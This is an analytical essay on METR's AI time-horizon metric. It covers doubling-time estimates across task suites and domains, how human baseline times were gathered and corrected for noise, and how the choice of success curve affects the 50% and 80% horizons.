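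Putting TH2's horizons on the same trend line as the earlier ones would be a mistake. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 by the earlier measurements, and the best public model in November had one of 27 hours on TH2. Joining the two numbers gives 1.2 doublings in about nine months, or a doubling time of seven or eight months. TH2's own trend is about twice as fast. If the 27-hour model lies on that trend, the best model in February would have had a horizon of about five hours on TH2, not 12.

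The gap has at least two possible explanations. The 12-hour figure may have been too high, which would fit Barry's finding of 7 hours on private tasks and his view that noise in the task lengths inflates the best models' horizons. TH2's tasks may also be harder for their length than TH1.1's. In either case, the change of suite has probably shifted horizons by around a factor of two, and a doubling time only makes sense when all the horizons used to calculate it come from the same suite.

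A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is 16% shorter than METR's January estimate of 131 days, but the difference is weak evidence that progress has sped up. The January revision alone shortened the estimate for models since 2023 by 21%, with about two-thirds of the tasks carried over and mostly the same models. Another revision of that size could move the 3.6-month estimate to anywhere from 2.9 to 4.5 months, a range that includes January's 131 days (4.3 months), although one revision is a poor basis for an error bar. Both estimates do point to much faster growth than the original seven months, and a revision like January's would be far too small to close that gap.

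TH2 will also saturate if its trend continues. Another year of doubling every 3.6 months would raise the best model's time horizon from 27 hours to around 270. To include tasks even twice that long, METR would need some that take a skilled person about 540 hours, or more than three months of full-time work.

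## Which kinds of work the tasks represent

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its doubling times describe progress on that kind of work. Several groups have applied the method to other kinds. Because timing people is expensive, most of these groups got the human times some other way, and in one case doing so roughly halved the doubling time.

### Nine benchmarks

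The broadest attempt is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR used nine existing benchmarks instead of running its own tests, choosing ones with public scores for many models and some basis for estimating how long each task takes a person.

Public scores are usually a single percentage for the whole benchmark, whereas METR's normal fit needs each model's result on each task. Where METR could get scores for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, it looked for the horizon $h$ and curve slope $\beta$ that made those scores most likely. Where it had only one percentage, it assumed a $\beta$ of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and solved for the $h$ at which the predicted average equals the model's score $s$:

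$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t_i)\big)=s$$

Here $t_i$ is the human time for task $i$ and $N$ is the number of tasks. (For multiple-choice questions, METR also allowed for lucky guesses.)

On METR's own suite, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the proper estimate. It does worse when $\beta$ is far from 0.6. If a benchmark's tasks are all about the same length, a rise in the best score from 20% to 80% counts as 4.6 doublings when $\beta$ is 0.6, but only 2.3 when $\beta$ is 1.2. LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming problems, has a $\beta$ well above 0.6, so the shortcut made its trend too steep. METR had the data to use the better method there, but not for every benchmark.

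METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% (a $\beta$ below 0.25). Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, was excluded because video length had little effect on success. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82% right on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By extrapolation, its score would fall to 50% only on videos of more than 1,000 minutes. The rule is sensible, but it also narrows the spread of results by removing benchmarks whose nearly flat success curves produce extreme horizons.

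These are the doubling times for the main domains outside METR's own suite:

| Work | Where the human times came from | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Average of two experts' times | 2–6 months |
| Contest maths (Mock AIME) | A guess at how test-takers should divide three hours among 15 questions | about 3 months |
| Contest maths (MATH) | Thomas Kwa timing himself on 28 questions | 2–6 months |
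| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | Kwa's typical times when practising for job interviews | 2–6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | Recorded human demonstrations | similar to the above |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | Distance between driver interventions, at assumed speeds | about 20 months |

"Similar" is a loose term here. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every six months grows fourfold, and one that doubles every two months grows 64-fold. The driving horizon grew by about half.

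Horizon lengths differ even more. Science, maths and programming had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, in line with METR's suite at the time. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs through the screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at four months per doubling. METR suspected that poor tools were the cause, since the OSWorld paper had found inaccurate mouse clicks in over 75% of the failures it sampled. But models also did badly on WebArena, where inaccurate clicks may not be the reason.

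### What has been updated since

METR has replaced its software figures twice, most recently with the 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues. In January 2026, it was still giving the 40- to 100-fold gap for visual computer use (METR, 2026). That figure is based on the best agents of March 2025, so it is a poor guide to the gap now.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits METR-style horizons to models' results on Project Euler, a collection of computational maths problems. It treats the horizons as summaries of that benchmark only, because they depend on the human baseline and family of problems chosen.

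Cybersecurity now has its own trend lines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025, it estimated that models' 80% time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months for models since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came in well above the trend, but AISI could not tell how far above because they solved nearly all of the six longest tasks. When AISI fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons over a similar period, it got a doubling time of 4.2 months.

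Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found slower growth in hacking ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the firm's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The work included a new set of 291 tasks, and ten professionals helped calibrate the time estimates, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter.

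### A steeper slope from the same field

Slopes can also differ a lot within software. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time on SWE-bench Verified that was about half the one on METR's tasks. Of the six models they measured on both, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1, the strongest, had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon therefore doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified.

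The annotators' time estimates would produce this pattern, since they were much lower than the times METR's contractors took on the shortest tasks but about right on the two-hour ones. A weak model's horizon depends mostly on short tasks, and a strong model's depends mostly on longer ones.

The annotators had in mind an engineer who already knew the code, and that familiarity saves a lot of time. When METR gave its contractors issues from one of its own software projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR reused the SWE-bench annotations in its July study, so the SWE-bench trend there has the same problem.

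### Human times estimated by language models

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems, such as recognising a shape from a noisy scatter of points. Its author could not afford to time people, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses four language models' estimates of how long a median AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on each problem. The models' estimates sometimes differed from one another by more than a factor of ten.

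With these estimates, the horizon rises from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). The post compares this with METR's doubling time of seven months, but METR's trend since 2023 is a better match for the period, and its doubling time of 4.3 months is within the WeirdML interval.

The author also guessed the times for three of the problems before looking at the models' answers. These guesses were lower than the models' estimates by a factor of 3 for the easiest score and 8 for the hardest. Adjusting all the estimates to match cuts the horizons by similar factors and lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months. If the author is right, the language models overstate the times for hard tasks more than for easy ones, which is the stretching error described earlier, with a $k$ of about 1.2.

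A check on GPT-5 also found that goals that supposedly take a person equally long were not equally hard for the model. Its horizon was shorter when the author used only the high scores than with only the low ones. The author's explanation is that reaching a low score can require a lot of routine code, which AI writes easily, while a high score can require one clever idea.

As in the July study, the levels agree much less than the slopes. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 38 hours on WeirdML before the adjustment, 12 hours on METR's suite and about three hours on the Lyptus tasks.

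### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

All of these tasks are technical. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested models on work from most of the US economy. They had GPT-5 write short, realistic examples of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do in each occupation. Each example was answered by five models from a pool of 41. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that they came from AI. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The raters also reported how long the task takes. The dataset has 6,648 tasks and about 60,800 ratings.

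Models scored 7 or better 60% of the time, and the success rate was only 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. In log-odds, the slope was −0.27 per tenfold increase in length, compared with −1.08 when the researchers fitted METR's data. In half of the 22 job families, they could not distinguish the slope from zero.

In METR's units, −0.27 per tenfold increase is a $\beta$ of about 0.08 per doubling, a third of the cutoff in the July study. These tasks would therefore almost certainly not qualify for a time horizon under METR's rule.

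Mertens and colleagues still calculate a doubling time, which comes to 2.7 months, but they warn that flat curves make such figures misleadingly short. Suppose newer models gain $\delta$ in log-odds each month, and each doubling of task length costs them $\beta$. The task length at any fixed success rate then doubles every

$$D=\frac{\beta}{\delta}$$

months. A small $\beta$ therefore gives a short doubling time even if success rates rise slowly. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models went from 60% to 70% success on 1.5-hour tasks. With a doubling time of 2.7 months, the task length at which they succeed 60% of the time grew more than 40-fold over the same period, from 1.5 hours to over 60. If length mattered as much as it does in METR's data, the same gain in log-odds would give a doubling time of about 11 months.

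Requiring better answers shortens the doubling time even further, to 2.4 months at the quality of an average worker and 1.6 months at superior quality. Mertens and colleagues describe this as faster progress, but their other measure shows slower progress at higher standards. The failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve at the lowest standard and 3.2 to 4.5 years at the highest. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which seems right for data like these.

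The slope for computer and mathematical jobs was −0.29, so the field of work does not explain why the curve is so flat. Errors in the reported times could flatten it somewhat, but a typical time would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap with METR. Mertens and colleagues think the more likely reason is that METR's problems have clear-cut answers and theirs are open-ended. The format may matter too, since each prompt contained everything the model needed in about 150 words and answers were limited to 700 words. The computer and mathematical tasks supposedly take people 20 hours on average, and a 700-word answer probably does not test most of what makes that work difficult.

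### One exponential or many

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, and the later work on cybersecurity and WeirdML also found rapid growth. The groups used different tasks and got their human completion times in different ways, so METR's trend is unlikely to be a quirk of its own task suite.

They did not find a common rate. Even without the labour-market tasks, doubling times range from a little over two months to about 20 months. An average would depend on which domains went into it, and there is no obvious way to weight driving against contest maths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether horizon length is a suitable way to compare AI performance across a wide range of domains. The video and labour-market results support that doubt, at least for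 work where longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

The choice of domains also probably makes progress look faster than it is. People tend to build benchmarks around tasks just out of reach for current models, which METR warned could favour domains that were about to improve. Most benchmarks also have automatic scoring, which makes it easier for developers to train models on similar tasks. Results can be very different for work without such scoring. In METR's November 2026 tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. This is a single measurement, though, so it doesn't show how fast models are improving at such work.

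Mertens and colleagues avoid part of this problem by starting from a list of what workers do. But they kept only the 63% of tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least a tenth of the time, and they used only examples that a model could complete in text alone. Their data cover management and partly cover nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US. METR's July study covered almost none of the key skills of either.

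## How long the tasks take people

METR states every time horizon in hours of human work, so each point on its chart depends on how long a few people took on particular tasks, or on someone's guess at how long people would take. To time people, METR had to decide whom to hire, how to pay them, when to stop them, what to do about failed attempts, and how to combine the times of successful ones.

### Hiring and paying the baseliners

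METR recruited its HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts. *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's article for Transformer, makes this one of its main objections. The 140 engineers METR recruited typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. They made 563 attempts, about four each.

Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who completed a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person got a second bonus twice that size. Witkin objects that people on an hourly wage earn more by working slowly, and that most could not expect to earn the speed bonus.

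On a task that takes people four hours on average, at a rate of $80 an hour, someone who succeeds in three hours earns $240 in wages and a $160 bonus, or $400 in total. Someone who succeeds in five hours earns $560. The quicker person earns more only by being the fastest of all, which adds $320. With three or four people per task, that is far from certain, so Witkin is right about the pay for a single task. But the quicker person still earns more per hour ($133 against $112), so a baseliner with other well-paid work available would want to finish early.

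Witkin did not measure how much the pay rules slowed anyone down, and a slowdown by the same factor on every task would not change the doubling time.

### What happens to failed attempts

A baseliner on an HCAST task tries to reach a target score, and METR records the time if they succeed. Of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, only 286 succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 on the very short SWAA tasks. Baseliners could drop a task if they were making no progress, and METR stopped most of them at around eight hours, according to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*.

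METR leaves the failures out and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in 2 hours, another in 4.5, and the third is still stuck when time runs out at 8 hours. The task's length then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Task length |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the two successes (METR's rule) | 3.0 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of the two successes | 3.25 hours |
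| Geometric mean, treating the failure as a finish at 8 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Treating the failure as "more than 8 hours" | about 4.9 hours |

The last row uses survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Here, the failure is treated as showing only that this person would have needed more than eight hours. The estimate depends on an assumption about how widely people's times vary, and the figure here uses the spread that Alex Barry estimated for METR's baseliners.

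The choice of average makes little difference in this example, though across METR's tasks the arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher. The failed attempt matters much more. If the second person had also given up, METR would have recorded 2 hours, and the task would have looked shorter because fewer people finished it.

The HCAST contributor gives a more extreme hypothetical case, in which one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. With an eight-hour limit, the successful times on both tasks would be spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours. METR would record about four hours for both, although people need an average of 5.5 hours for the first and about 50 for the second. Only the failures would show the difference, since 78% of people would finish the first task in time and 7% the second.

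In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa explains that METR drops failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. He agrees that counting failures would make the estimated task lengths longer. His reason is fair for an attempt that someone abandoned after an hour to do something else, but not for one still under way at the eight-hour limit, which tells us a lot about how long the task takes. Kwa thought that METR's conventions were reasonable judgment calls and that applying them consistently mattered most.

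ErnestScribbler would add 28–47% to horizons to account for failed attempts, which is about a third to a half of a doubling. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the increase would mean they reach any given length one to two months earlier.

RE-Bench avoids the problem by fixing how long people work and measuring their score. METR counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours. Nobody has to finish, so METR has no failures to discard. But the eight hours describe how long METR let people work, and a person might need much less or much more time to reach a given goal.

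### Tasks that nobody has timed

For a task without a usable baseline, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help. METR also uses the times of people who tried a task during quality checks. Only 5 of TH1.1's 31 longest tasks had lengths based on human times. Those may be the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which all have a fixed eight-hour rating, in which case METR had no measured time for any task longer than eight hours.

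The HCAST contributor saw how METR made one of these estimates. Nobody had completed the contributor's task as a baseline, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester whom the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the playtester both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor vouches for the honesty of both but dislikes the incentive. METR's dataset also lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

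To see whether such errors mattered, the contributor rebuilt METR's analysis without the estimated tasks. The forecasts barely changed. AI would still reach month-long tasks before 2030 on the overall trend, or before 2028 on the trend since GPT-4o. This may be because models failed nearly all of the estimated tasks anyway. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a curve slope of 0.6, the success curve predicts 10% success on a 12-hour task and 8% on an 18-hour one, so mistaking one length for the other would make little difference.

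The contributor warned that this would stop being true as models improved. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the same two predictions are 50% and 41%, so an error in the task's length affects the fit much more. Cotra cautioned against taking the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, partly because the lengths of the long tasks involve guesswork.

The contributor also worries that the two sources of task lengths could be wrong in opposite directions. Dropping failures makes the baselined tasks look too short, while the pay for playtesters may make the estimated ones look too long. Suppose METR records a 4-hour task as taking 3 hours and a 16-hour task as taking 24. A model that advances from the first to the second has gone through two doublings, but METR would count three. Neither error is large by the standards of this data, but together they would make progress over that range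 look 50% faster.

METR relies on estimates even more for TH2, as Faisal reported, and the November 2026 post by Kinniment and colleagues has an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining. Cost is an obvious reason to estimate. At the HCAST rates, one attempt at a 100-hour task would cost $5,000 to $10,000 before bonuses. If half of all attempts failed, as in the original data, METR would need about six attempts to get three successful times, at a cost of $30,000 to $60,000 for one task. A METR author told the HCAST contributor that the group had spent just over $150,000 on baselining for the whole original paper. The same author wished that every task had a baseline but did not expect METR to achieve this before it moved on to a different way of arguing that models are safe.

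### How far off the recorded lengths are

In March 2026, Barry estimated the size of these errors for METR. For baselines, he looked at tasks that several people had completed and measured how much their times differed. For estimates, he used tasks that METR had estimated and someone had later completed. He concluded that 80% of single attempts are within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4.

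Averaging several people's attempts reduces the error in baselined task times, but estimated times have no repeated attempts to average. The original HCAST and RE-Bench data had about 3.5 successful attempts per baselined task. In Barry's model, the geometric mean of three attempts has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true value.

Even the factor of 4 may be too optimistic for the longest tasks. Barry could check estimates only for tasks that somebody had finished, but estimates are most needed for tasks that nobody finished. He also assumes that estimates are right on average, so his model leaves out any general tendency to guess too high or too low.

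Random errors in the recorded task lengths don't cancel out near the top of the suite. Suppose that the true lengths of the harder tasks centre on 4 hours and vary about as widely as the errors do. A task that METR records at 16 hours will then typically take about 8, because there are many more tasks of 4 to 8 hours that someone could have overestimated than tasks of 32 or 64 hours that someone could have underestimated. A model that solves the task still gets credit for 16 hours of work.

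Noise in the recorded task times inflates the 50% horizons of the best models in particular, because those horizons depend on the longest tasks. Barry thinks the same noise makes 80% horizons too short. If METR records a 4-hour task as taking 30 minutes and a model fails it, the model appears unreliable at easy work.

Barry estimated the effect in two ways. The simpler was to cap every recorded task length at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some of these horizons stayed above 8 hours, which he took as a sign that a few extreme overestimates of task length did not explain the high figures. The cap is only a partial correction, since it leaves unchanged a 2-hour task that METR has recorded at 6 hours. It also shortens some tasks that really do take longer than 8 hours.

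His other approach, called SIMEX (for "simulate and extrapolate"), makes the data worse in order to find out what better data would show:

1. Multiply each recorded length by a random factor. Estimated tasks get more noise, tasks with several successful baselines get less, and SWAA tasks get none.
2. Fit the success curve to the altered data and note the horizon. Do this for 200 altered datasets at each of several noise levels.
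3. Work out how the horizon changes as noise increases, then follow that relationship back to the point where no noise is left.

If $\lambda$ is the variance of the added noise as a multiple of the noise already present, Barry's fitted relationship is

$$h(\lambda) = h_{\text{recorded}}\; e^{b\lambda}$$

Here $b$ measures how strongly noise inflates the horizon. Setting $\lambda = 1$ doubles the noise variance, and setting $\lambda = -1$ removes it. Barry's correction of roughly 30% would reduce Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 8.4 hours. Equivalently, doubling the noise variance would raise it to about 17 hours.

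His full range of possible corrections would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from 12 hours down to less than 5. This uncertainty is inherent in the method, which can add noise to the data but not remove it, so he has to guess what removing it would do. In his simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes did not change the horizon.

### What this does to the doubling time

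METR treats each task's length as exact. The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the lengths that are only estimates, as well as for failed attempts and the small number of attempts per task. Doubling times changed by less than 10%. A 10% change in METR's doubling time of 131 days would make it about 118 or 144 days.

The confidence intervals around individual horizons widened by 14%, which is surprisingly little given how noisy the times are, but they were already very wide because there were few tasks. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for a systematic error is close to Barry's figure for the spread between people, a factor of 2.2 for one standard deviation of noise in a single attempt.

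The effect could be larger if stronger baseliners did the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test. Suppose average engineers do the one-hour tasks, and people who work twice as fast do the eight-hour ones. An average engineer would need 16 hours for those longer tasks, so METR would record three doublings instead of four, and the published doubling time would be a third too long. Discarding failures could have a similar effect even if METR assigned people to tasks at random, because weaker baseliners would drop out of the data on hard tasks. Checking for this would require comparing the same people's times across tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

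Tom Cunningham worries that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the long tasks could distort the 2025 acceleration. His concern is compatible with ErnestScribbler's finding. If the errors in 26 estimates were independent, they would largely cancel in the average, which would have an 80% chance of being within about 30% of the truth. An error shared by all the estimates would not cancel, and it would affect the newest models most.

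Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed in November with 320 minutes, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months. If overestimates of how long tasks take people had raised the figure for Opus 4.5 by a third, its horizon would really be 240 minutes and the doubling time 4.5 months. To get back to the original doubling time of seven months, the figure would have to be 2.2 times too high. Errors in the estimates for long tasks could fairly easily account for part of the 2025 acceleration, but explaining all of it would take a large error in one direction.

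### Whether these were the right people to time

METR's baseliners were skilled, but they often worked outside their speciality and had not seen the project before. METR watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a port. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin argues in Transformer that this is strong evidence that the recorded times are too long.

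He also argues that the error distorts the slope. Short tasks take everyone at least a few minutes, but an expert in the right field might finish a long one in a fraction of the recorded time. A better sample would therefore reduce the recorded times for long tasks more than for short ones, and the true doubling time would be longer than METR's estimate.

That could happen, but the time people spent reading instructions would have the opposite effect. If every task includes 5 minutes of reading, a recorded 10 minutes is only 5 minutes of real work, while a recorded 8 hours is still almost 8 hours. Real work doubles 6.6 times between those two tasks, but recorded time doubles only 5.6 times, which makes the measured doubling time nearly a fifth too long. The contractors' few times on SWE-bench Verified suggest that unfamiliar code has a similar effect. Neither result is much evidence about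 experts who know a whole field well, so Witkin may still be right about them.

The choice of people does affect the level of the estimates. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code, a gap equal to 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months of progress at the latest rate. Witkin gives the example of a task that takes a baseliner five hours and a specialist one hour. If an AI can do the task, describing it as five hours of human work exaggerates how much of a specialist's time the AI would save.

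METR agrees on its results page that its times are probably too long for experts, but it has evidence that supports using contractors' times. When Kwa and colleagues ran agents on the same internal issues, the agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Like a contractor, an agent starts without knowing the code, so a contractor's time better predicts whether it will succeed. An employer who wants to know how much work an AI could save an experienced employee needs the employee's own time, which will often be much shorter.

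Witkin also objects to the sample itself. METR never calculated confidence intervals for its human times, and he argues that nobody could do so properly, because the baseliners came from one professional network and many of them did several tasks. Barry and ErnestScribbler have since estimated how much these people's times vary, but no analysis of the same people can show how different a random sample of engineers would be. METR gave Transformer no comment before publication. One reader suggested that Witkin write down a prediction of how much faster a differently paid sample would be, and ask METR or another group to test it.

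A METR author had already told the HCAST contributor that the group was most confident in the paper's claim that progress on its tasks was exponential, less confident in the exact doubling time, and less still in the horizons of particular models. It was least confident that any of this applied to real software work.

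## The success threshold and the fitted curve

Besides the 50% horizon, METR publishes an 80% horizon for each model, which looks more useful to anyone who would not give a model tasks it fails half the time. METR fits one success curve to each model's results and reads both horizons off it, so the 80% horizon requires no extra testing but depends on the curve's shape as well as on the results.

### From one threshold to another

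The $p$ horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success with probability $p$. Written with natural logarithms, METR's curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

At 80%, the fraction in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\gamma}$. Here $\gamma$ is the curve slope $\beta$ in different units. The log-odds of success drop by $\beta$ each time a task doubles in length and by $\gamma$ each time it becomes 2.72 times as long, so $\gamma = \beta/0.693$.

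METR's average $\beta$ of 0.6 corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 0.87, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has a flatter curve, with a $\gamma$ of about 0.6, so its 80% horizon should be $(1/4)^{1/0.6}$, or a tenth, of its 50% horizon. Alex Barry's March 2026 note for METR gives horizons of 12 hours at 50% and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which fits this ratio.

An agent at its 80% horizon is closer to nearly always solving most tasks of that length and nearly always failing the rest than to succeeding four times in five on each one. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, all of an agent's runs on a task should end the same way about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happens 83% of the time.

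### Why the 50% and 80% trends agree

In doublings, the relation between the two horizons is

$$\log_2 t_{80} = \log_2 h - \frac{2}{\gamma}$$

If every model has the same slope $\gamma$, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two doubling times are equal. They can differ only if the slope drifts between older and newer models. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles three times in a year while the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon grows from 5 to 10. The 80% horizon then doubles only twice, so its doubling time is six months instead of four.

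Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. Over the six years from GPT-2 to o3, that difference adds up to about a sixth of a doubling, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon shrank by roughly a tenth.

This is weak support for the 50% trend. Thomas Kwa wrote in his January 2026 note for METR that the two horizons are not fully independent, because a two-parameter curve cannot fit high and low success rates separately. If a model improves on tasks it solves a fifth of the time, its 80% horizon can fall. For the earliest models, the 80% horizon can depend on extrapolating the curve to tasks shorter than any in the suite. GPT-2 solved only 40% of the very short SWAA tasks. With a 50% horizon of two seconds and a fivefold ratio between the two horizons, its 80%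 horizon would be 0.4 seconds, while the shortest task takes one second.

The agreement between the two trends shows that models have not become much more or less consistent for their level of ability. It is not evidence that the task lengths or the choice of tasks are right, because an error in either would usually shift both trends in the same way.

A better test is to let the data determine the shape of the curve. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) did this for 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, using isotonic regression, which assumes only that success rates never rise as tasks get longer. With METR's logistic curve, the doubling time was 121 days at both the 50% and 80% success thresholds. With isotonic regression, it was 130 days at 50% and 111 days at 80%, so the 80% horizon grew about 17% faster than the 50% horizon.

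The free curve is also much noisier. It gives OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, horizons of 46.5 minutes at 50% and 3 minutes at 80%. For o3, seven months later, it gives 1.6 hours and 51 minutes, so the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon grew 17-fold. Much of the jump in the 80% horizon may come from the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. The 19-day gap between Gulyas's two doubling times is therefore not good evidence that reliability is improving faster than the headline trend.

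Gulyas also calculated a summary measure that averages over the whole curve instead of using a threshold. It doubled every 128 days with the logistic curve and every 130 days with the free curve. This looks like a sensible alternative to a single crossing point for anyone interested only in the rate of growth.

The curve matters a lot more for the level. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. One commenter took the 25 minutes as strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential trend in AI 2027, which had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. Gulyas's free curve puts GPT-5's 80% horizon at 1.1 hours, though part of the difference probably comes from METR's change of suite. That is 1.9 doublings short of four hours, while 25 minutes is 3.3 doublings short. The same method gives only 1.7 hours for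 GPT-5.2, released that December, so the commenter's conclusion still holds, but the forecast missed by less than the 25-minute figure suggested.

### How failing easy tasks lengthens the horizon

METR fits the curve that makes the observed results most likely. Each failure adds a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the curve's predicted probability of failure. If the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, a failure adds 0.69. If it predicted 99.9%, a failure adds 6.9, ten times as much.

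AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so a few failures there add a large penalty to the fit and make the whole curve flatter. The flatter curve falls below 80% success at a shorter task length than the steep curve would, and reaches 50% at a longer one. Results on very long tasks could constrain the curve at the long end, but the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

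Barry tested how much this matters for Opus 4.6 by altering its record to show success on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell from ten to a little over four, within the range Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models.

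The two curves cross between five and six hours. The improved record predicts more success on tasks shorter than that but less on longer ones, even though none of the results on the longer tasks changed. Better results on easy tasks should not lower a measure of ability. This drop means that some of the 12-hour figure comes from mistakes on easy tasks. Barry found no other model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, probably because Opus 4.6's horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

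### The penalty METR removed in March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code was flattening the curves for a different reason. Instead of simply maximising the log-likelihood $L$, which measures how well the curve explains the results, it maximised

$$C\,L - \beta^2$$

with $C$ set to 10. Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it to avoid extreme estimates when data are thin. Here it rewarded small slopes, so every curve came out somewhat too shallow. Barry calls it a modelling mistake and sees no good reason to pull slopes towards zero.

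The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. It flattens the fitted curve, but the curve must still match the model's overall success rate, so it pivots around the lengths where most tasks lie. This lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon, which is already longer than most tasks, and shortens a weak model's, which is already shorter than most. The penalty also generally lowered 80% horizons.

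METR has since set $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is the corrected figure. If the correction cut it by 20%, the old method would have given 15 hours.

The mistake made the early models' time horizons too short and the newest ones too long, so it also made progress look a little faster. METR's doubling time of 131 days dates from January, before the correction. If the newest horizon used in that estimate was 25% too long, as a 20% cut implies, the error added a third of one doubling to the 6.5 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Correcting it should lengthen the doubling time by about a week, and correcting the early models' horizons would lengthen it slightly more.

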